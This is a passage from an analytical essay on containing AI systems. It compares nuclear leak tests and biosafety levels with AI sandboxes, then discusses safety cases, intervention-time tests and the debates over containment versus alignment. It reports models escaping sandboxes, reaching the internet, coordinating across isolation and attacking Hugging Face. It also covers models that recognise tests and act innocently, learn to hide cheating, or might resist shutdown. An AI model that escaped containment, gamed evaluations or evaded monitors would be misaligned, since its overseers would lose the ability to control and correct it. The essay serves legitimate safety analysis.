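A nuclear reactor's containment building is a thick shell meant to hold in radioactive steam and gas after an accident. It leaks slightly, and American rules allow this up to a limit. The operator must pump the building up to the highest pressure expected in the accident it was designed for and measure how much air escapes. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the limit is often 0.1% of the building's air, by weight, per day. At that rate, about 3% of the air would escape in 30 days. Before the reactor restarts, the measured leakage generally has to be below 75% of the limit, which leaves room for seals to wear before the next test.

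With those figures, a building that leaks 0.07% a day passes and one that leaks 0.08% fails, though they hardly differ physically. The cutoff is still useful because engineers use the maximum leakage to calculate how much radiation people nearby would receive. That calculation holds for a building that passes but not for one that exceeds the maximum. Unger could have said that the building wasn't really sealed, and the operator could have agreed without changing anything.

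Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels. The organisms and requirements below are typical examples from American practice.

| Level | Typical organism | Examples of what the laboratory must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | A sink for washing hands |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections | Safety cabinets for work that could produce splashes or airborne droplets |
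| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and filtered exhaust |

The biosafety levels are a matter of degree, but most requirements within each level are pass or fail. Air either flows into the laboratory from the corridor or it doesn't, and excellent doors won't make up for air that flows the wrong way. This deals with the auditor's problem of the average score. Having several levels also lets the standard vary with the danger, since the laboratory picks its level by assessing the organism and the planned work.

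Even level 4 laboratories, which are called "maximum containment", don't guarantee that nothing gets out, and the people who work in them know this. The exhaust air typically goes through two high-efficiency filters in a row, each of which catches at least 99.97% of particles of the size that is hardest to trap. If the filters work independently, at most about one such particle in 11 million gets past both.

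Unlike steam or bacteria, an AI can study whatever contains it and look for weaknesses. A containment shell that passed its leak test last year will probably pass this year unless something has worn out, but an AI sandbox may fail as soon as a better model goes into it. A leak test for AI therefore has to include models that try to escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet from its training systems, escape their boundaries, or contact agents from which they are supposed to be isolated. A pass is good evidence that the systems can contain the models that took part, but weaker evidence that they can contain a stronger model still in training, which is the one the company most needs to contain.

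### Safety cases

A safety case uses evidence that comes in degrees to support a yes-or-no decision. Feakins and colleagues trace the practice to older safety-critical industries, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied it to advanced AI. Two of the paper's four kinds of argument bear most directly on containment. A developer can argue that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the control measures around it are strong enough to prevent one.

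On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

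Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out how the guidelines would work:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case. It covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
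3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, the system pauses training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

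Most of the evidence in a safety case is a matter of degree, but the decision to go ahead with the run is yes or no. The veto also avoids averaging, because one worried reviewer can stop a run that two others support. It is unclear whether a reviewer would use the veto on a run that has already cost a great deal. OpenAI has tried to give its managers a reason to care about the safety case by making the senior person in charge of a run directly accountable for it and counting this in performance reviews.

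By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Within this graded system, it had also set a simple rule that frontier models should train without live internet access, which an inspector could check without a theory of containment.

A safety case can still be wrong, as it was for the training run that reached the internet on 20 September. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), the case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The monitoring did catch this run, but a later review found other requests that had got out and that the monitor had not treated seriously enough. Still, having the assumptions in writing made it possible to identify exactly what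 had failed. Zinner also points out that the published summary doesn't cover what should happen after detection, which is where much went wrong.

### Can anyone stop it in time?

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a more practical test, written with military systems in mind. Accountable people must be able to act in time to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope. If they can't, control has failed for that operation, whatever the system intended.

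The article's example is a logistics system that redirects shipments. An operator finds that the data is unreliable and withdraws the system's authority. The main screen confirms the withdrawal, and the operator believes the system has stopped. But another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps changing shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them.

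The time needed has four parts, so the test amounts to an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene + time to confirm < time until unacceptable harm.

No single time limit suits every system. A person may have days to correct a bad recommendation about office supplies but less than a second to stop a command to an industrial machine. When events move too fast for people, they have to set limits in advance and enforce them in ways the AI can't change, so for such systems the test again depends on ordinary boundaries. The slowest responses also matter, because an average can hide them. If 99 interventions take five minutes each and one takes ten hours, the average is about 11 minutes, which could look excellent in a report even though the ten-hour delay was the only one that mattered.

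The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's procedures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both targets are met, staff decide within an hour, but they still have to stop the system and check that it has stopped. That would have been soon enough to interrupt much of the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to spread through the company's systems, but too late for many of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour.

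According to Zinner, the monitoring on 20 September flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and nobody ended it until about two and a half hours after the alert. Control failed if staff had only an hour to act, but it was adequate, though slow, if they had a day. The model did little harm in those hours, which suggests that control was adequate, but it would be a mistake to judge a response time by what the model happened to do before it was stopped.

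The Eurasia Review article allows for answers other than yes or no. Evidence that a system exceeded its authority shows a boundary violation, and evidence that people couldn't contain the activity in time shows a failure of control. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified. The organisation should then reduce the system's permissions in proportion to the uncertainty and move to a safer, already tested way of working, rather than carry on because nobody can prove that anything is wrong. This is probably the article's most useful suggestion, since many of the failures of 2026 went unnoticed for days or months. During that time, "contained" would have been the wrong answer, but nobody had the evidence to say "not contained".

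The test covers only actions outside the authorised scope, so it wouldn't catch an agent that did harm with permissions it should not have been given. And an organisation can pass only if it can tolerate stopping the system. A hospital or an army that can't function without a system will hesitate to switch it off, so the article recommends that operators practise doing essential work without the AI.

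### Who sets the threshold?

The quality of a threshold depends on the judgement of whoever sets it, and so far developers have mostly set their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes developers' safety policies as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says that it also works on lesser harms and set the bar high to give the worst ones enough attention. That is a reasonable way for a company to set its own priorities, but it is less obvious that a company should decide for everyone else how large a disaster has to be before the strictest rules apply.

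Developers know the most about their systems, but they also gain from continuing. An outside body, for its part, might set a threshold that was obsolete within months. Zinner's main complaint is that after a containment failure, the laboratory that lost control decides when it is safe to start again. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies shouldn't ship products until they are in control, and he welcomed outside auditors. Under his approach, though, the company still decides whether it is in control. The senior reviewers who can veto decisions at OpenAI are all its employees, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

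In the nuclear industry, the operator carries out the leak test but can't raise the permitted leakage without the regulator's approval. AI companies have begun to ask for something similar. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes on OpenAI's behalf that the company wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to lower its threshold because a rival had done so, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's pledge. But a body that answered only to those three companies could lower the threshold for all of them at once.

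By December, OpenAI was also proposing common thresholds at which every laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and what a laboratory would have to do to pass it.

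## Is containment an aim in itself or a stage on the way to alignment?

A laboratory that passes a safety check can build a more capable model, which it then has to contain too. Whether this ever stops depends on what the containment is for. Some people expect to contain AI for as long as it exists, while others want to contain a system only until they have made it trustworthy.

A developer who needs containment for only a few years, as a stage on the way to alignment, can accept a much worse container than one who needs it permanently, because a small yearly chance of escape may be acceptable over five years but not over a century.

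### Control before steering

In January 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote on X that "you can't steer something you can't control". According to the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*, he added that without containment, alignment amounts to asking nicely. Two months earlier, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) had described containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it care enough about humans not to harm them. He thinks every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep a self-improving superintelligence both contained and aligned, constantly and forever. He admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to do this.

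Containment has to come before alignment because alignment takes several attempts. When developers find a fault in how a model behaves, they have to stop the model, change it and start it again. They can't do that if it has copied itself elsewhere or can block the change. The slogan about steering is less obvious than it sounds, because containment only keeps a system out of certain places, while training shapes where it tries to go, as when a shepherd steers a well-trained dog without a lead. The need for repeated attempts is a good argument for containment, but only for as long as developers still have corrections to make.

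Suleyman wants containment to be permanent, which needs a further argument. He doesn't claim to know how to contain a self-improving system forever, so he would rather build systems that specialise in a particular field and have limited autonomy. He thinks these would be easier to contain and align. His main example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's notoriously difficult case challenges, of which he says human doctors solve about 20% at best. A diagnostic system doesn't need a bank account or the ability to rewrite itself. But Microsoft describes this one as an "orchestrator", so the specialisation may lie partly in the software that coordinates the models rather than in the models themselves. If so, someone with access to those models could use them for other things.

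### A container for testing

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agree with Vinge that containment isn't a long-term solution. They treat it as a tool for developing AGI with two properties that are more robust than containment. The first is value learning, meaning the AGI learns what humans value and furthers it. The second is corrigibility, meaning it helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. They write that an AGI with both properties would not need containment, but that developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first try.

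They distrusted containers partly because of what they found in a public database of software flaws. Every major virtualisation or sandboxing tool they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and people were still finding more. They saw no reason to think that any of these tools would ever hold a smarter-than-human intelligence. They recommended combining several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole container. They also wanted work to start long before anyone needed the result, to give independent experts time to find the mistakes.

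Developers will probably loosen containment gradually. Anthropic has already widened Claude's access as better training and safeguards have made failures less likely. But even full alignment would not end the need for containment, because people could still steal the model's weights and retrain it, or hide instructions in the documents it reads.

### Is it safe to run the tests?

Using containment for testing is circular. Developers need to know how capable a new model is before they can tell whether a container will hold it, but they need such a container to test the model's capabilities. The events of 2026 showed that this problem arises in practice. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said their incidents happened during controlled evaluations. Tests meant to measure how dangerous the models were therefore caused some of the damage.

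Developers can break the circle if each model is only a little more capable than the last. Suppose they could rate models and containers on one scale, which nobody can really do. A container holds anything rated up to 100, and the current model is at 60. If each generation is 20% more capable, the next two will reach 72 and about 86, and the container will hold both. The one after that will reach about 104, so the developers have two generations to anticipate the problem and build a stronger container. If the next model is instead 70% more capable, it will reach 102 and the container will fail at the first test.

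The steps in 2026 seem to have been too large for the containers, or the developers were too slow to notice them. Future steps may be larger. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Speaking for himself, he says he expects capability to grow much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. If he is right, a margin of safety based on past progress would be too small.

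Developers can also begin with safer tests, such as short runs with no tools or network, and expand them later, much as aircraft makers taxi a new plane before flying it. But a safe test may not measure the dangerous ability. To find out how well a model breaks into computers, developers have to give it a computer to break into, although that computer doesn't have to be connected to anything else.

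### What good behaviour in a container shows

Even if containment works, developers still have to interpret the test results. Babcock and colleagues expected an unsafe AGI to falsify its tests to look safe. There is now some evidence of this in much weaker systems. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, cites 2025 research by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognised tests and acted innocently to pass them.

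A model's ability to recognise tests can make a good result almost useless as evidence of safety. Suppose half of all new models are safe and half are dangerous, safe ones always pass a certain test, and dangerous ones pass 10% of the time. A model that passes is then about 91% likely to be safe. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and always behave well when they do, but still pass only 10% of the time when they don't. They pass 82% of the time overall, and a model that passes is only about 55% likely to be safe, compared with 50% before the test. Repeating the test helps only if the model might fail to recognise it next time.

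Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, since a safe model has no obvious reason to pretend to be dangerous. But a test can make a model look worse than it is, because the model might do things in a simulation that it would never do to a real company. This difference seems to explain only part of what happened in Anthropic's evaluations.

Training a model until it stops failing its tests can make those tests much less useful. According to Christiano and Wiblin, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Passing a test could then mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has learned to hide it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a related fear among AI safety researchers, who expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason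 covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

Containment also limits what developers can learn about a system's alignment, because a system with no money, network access or allies has little to gain by rebelling. Its obedience doesn't show what it would do if it had all three. Developers can plant fake opportunities to rebel, as with Bostrom's honey pots, but a capable system may recognize them, and nobody can safely offer it a real chance to take over a country.

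Developers can study more than a contained model's behaviour. They can stop the model halfway through a task, examine its internal calculations, and run the task again with one detail changed. These methods depend less on the model's honesty than watching its behaviour does, but the science is immature. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says that these models are very difficult to understand. Containment can give developers time to study a system, but a long record of good behaviour while contained is not a sufficient reason to release it.

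### Never delegating much

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks people can get the benefits of AI agents without ever ceding much power to them. His 2025 article in Understanding AI, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, responds to a warning by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force companies, governments and armies to stop paying people to verify AI systems' decisions.

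Lee compares agents with employees, who usually get a key to their own office and access to the files they need. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. He thinks it suits AI better than people, because a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox with only what the task requires. Nobody has to watch the agent while it works there. The risk comes when the company uses the result, and software firms already manage that risk by running automatic tests, asking an experienced programmer to review the changes, and sometimes releasing them to 1% of users first. A hospital might test an update for months, while a video-game start-up might skip the formal review. Lee expects some organisations to supervise their agents badly, but he sees no reason to think that delegation leads towards an AI takeover.

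The comparison with employees has only partly held up since then. OpenAI gave its agents separate sandboxes, and they still found a way to pool their work. Narrow permissions for each agent don't necessarily limit what a thousand agents can do if they can pass messages to one another. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of what has happened. He also mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating malicious instructions, though nobody has seen such an attack in the wild.

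People can also review only so much. Suppose a firm's agents write 50,000 lines of code a day, and each of its ten programmers can carefully read 1,000. Together they can read a fifth of the code, so the firm has to slow the agents down, hire 40 more reviewers or accept code that nobody has read. Lee answers that programmers will have more time for review once they write less code themselves, and that agents can write more of the tests. That should help with ordinary mistakes, but it helps less with a misaligned agent, which might write tests that its own code is sure to pass.

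Some AI safety researchers want to extend limited delegation to far more capable systems, which they call bounded AI. A bounded system would excel in one field but remain weak in abilities, such as persuasion, that would let it do great damage elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a modest example, since it has been very useful to biologists and poses little danger by itself. If developers weren't sure a system was weak enough, they would also make certain that people could interrupt it before it did such damage.

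Bounded AI is least promising where the useful ability and the dangerous one are nearly the same. A system that repairs flaws in software, for example, must be able to find them. Developers also have to understand a field well enough to know which effects are safe, which rules out delegating all of alignment research because nobody understands it that well. Limited delegation could last indefinitely in some fields, but it may not be possible in the fields where people most want help.

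### When the keepers are outmatched

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, doubts that containment will work for long. In August 2026, shortly after the first disclosures, he told reporters that people won't keep control of these systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape". *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) also reports Hinton's argument that a defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. He expects smarter systems to form more complex intentions and be better at escaping.

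The asymmetry between attackers and defenders can also favor the defenders. A system that has to get past five alarms must succeed five times, while its keepers need to notice only once. This advantage depends on the alarms working independently and on somebody acting when one goes off, and developers could count on neither in 2026. Containers can also improve. In 2025, when some people still dismissed the problem as science fiction, Mickens's group at Harvard published ideas for hardware and software that would make escapes harder.

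But better containers don't fully answer Hinton's worry about a growing gap in ability between AI and humans. A prison designer can plan for a prisoner who is cleverer than most people, but it is much harder to plan for one who understands the prison better than anyone who built it or works in it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about systems far more capable than humans, and Yampolskiy thinks full control of them is impossible in principle. Even a formal proof like seL4's would not protect the people who read such a system's answers.

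How much this matters depends on whether people will get another chance after the first serious failure. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate between the podcaster Liron Shapira and the security entrepreneur Zack Korman, Korman expects failures to do harm without causing extinction, which would give people chances to learn and to stop. Shapira replies that he can't see anyone in a position to press the stop button. Korman answers that the government could bomb the data centre if a company lost control of its systems.

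Events in the summer of 2026 support Korman so far. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) relays a description of OpenAI's agents as a series of secret "civilizations" that formed, vanished and formed again. People could still shut them down each time. Christiano finds the attack on Hugging Face more worrying because he thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. An agent that did both would probably also try to stop people from shutting it down.

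### One laboratory's container

Even perfect containment of one developer's models does nothing about a rival's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses this wider problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Unlike containment, which limits what a finished system can do, capability restraint limits what people build.

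A single company can restrain itself by using up its lead over its rivals or by dropping out of the race. But a lead allows only a limited delay, and if the company drops out, those still in the race pose the original risk. Carlsmith therefore thinks that restraint often has to be collective, and that collective restraint is hardest to achieve between countries.

He illustrates the problem with a race between two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%, and if your rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between the one you would have chosen and the one your rival would have. To put values on these outcomes, suppose that extinction is worth 0 to you, your own world order 1, your rival's *v*, and the compromise halfway between, (1 + *v*)/2. If your rival holds back, then:

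- rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2

Holding back is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11, so you would prefer rushing only if you thought your rival's world order was nearly as bad as extinction. But if your rival rushes, you do better by rushing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they trust one another but otherwise settle for a hare. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith doesn't claim, however, that the real incentives favour slowing down, and a government that thinks the risk of extinction is imaginary would rush anyway.

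Restraint also has problems. Governments can monitor large collections of chips more easily than improvements in algorithms, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape the rules become more dangerous. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian governments, but he still wants countries to build the means to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines measures that would let governments coordinate such a halt.

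A laboratory still has reason to contain its own models. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face with a better container, whatever its rivals were doing. Collective restraint also depends on containment, since a country can't keep a promise to pause if its models escape or somebody steals their weights.

### Could containment hide the danger?

Some people who fear an AI takeover worry that containment will work just well enough to keep the public calm. They argue that if models keep improving and nobody solves alignment soon, disasters are bound to happen, and the early ones will be smaller because weaker models will cause them. One or two of these smaller disasters might persuade people to act, but tight containment could postpone the first disaster until models are much stronger. Meanwhile, a company could privately use a misaligned model to build its successor. They may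 want less talk of containment as a solution and more openness about what happens inside AI companies, but not necessarily weaker containment.

The argument depends on a disaster leading to sensible action, but it might lead to panic or to nothing. It also leaves out how much people can learn from failures that do little harm. A breach is easiest to recognise when somebody has stated a boundary in advance, so containers can produce warnings as well as suppress them. The 2026 incidents caused far less damage than a banking collapse would, yet they drew more attention to misalignment than years of theoretical papers had. People can learn from such failures only if companies disclose them, which is a reason to require disclosure rather than to contain models less.

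### If AI systems had interests

Another objection is that containment could wrong the system itself. Most people think it is wrong to lock up somebody who has done nothing, watch everything they do, and wipe their memory after each interview. Developers routinely do the equivalent to AI models. This is harmless if the models have no experiences or interests, but if a future system did have them, developers would need to justify treating it this way.

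In The Verge's *Mustafa Suleyman, CEO of Microsoft AI, said it’s “really, really dangerous”*, Suleyman criticises Anthropic for speculating about whether Claude is conscious, and says that AI systems should be contained tools that serve humanity. This is a view about what people should build, and it doesn't cover how to treat a system that turned out to have interests.

A better answer is to compare containment to quarantine. A state may confine people who have done nothing wrong if they might carry a deadly disease, but it should treat them decently and release them once the danger has passed. On this view, developers could justifiably contain a system with interests while they found out whether it was safe. Permanent containment would be much harder to justify, especially for a system that had proved trustworthy. The objection is also weaker if the system doesn't mind being contained. An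 AI might not share the human desire for freedom, although developers who trained it not to mind would have to justify that too.

### Where the positions disagree

For the systems of 2026, these positions lead to much the same recommendation, and probably none of their proponents would object to a stronger sandbox. Hinton doubts that people can contain AI for long, yet in October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for more containment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that their open letter сalled for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record failures. Suleyman would contain such models because he thinks control comes first, Babcock and colleagues because developers need to test them, and Lee because nobody should give an agent more access than its task requires.

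Lee starts to disagree with Babcock and colleagues about systems roughly as capable as the experts who supervise them. Lee's approach works if people can still review the results and recover from the mistakes that get through. Babcock and colleagues think this is when developers most need to use the container to make the system trustworthy, because the container may not hold the next system. The disagreement is partly about things nobody has evidence on yet, such as how quickly capabilities will grow and how well human reviewers will cope.

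When AI systems are far more capable than any human, these writers disagree less about containment than about what to do instead. Babcock and colleagues, Hinton, and Yudkowsky and Soares all doubt that a container would hold such systems, and Suleyman knows of no way to guarantee that it would. Lee's methods need human reviewers who can judge the AI's work. Hinton wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so it cares more about people than about itself. Babcock and colleagues hope for value learning and corrigibility, Suleyman would build specialised systems with limited autonomy, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build superhuman AI at all. Christiano would slow development now, until developers and governments have the security and rules they need to stop later. Slowing down would give people more time to pursue any of these plans, but its drawbacks would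 be greatest if Lee is right that ordinary supervision is enough.
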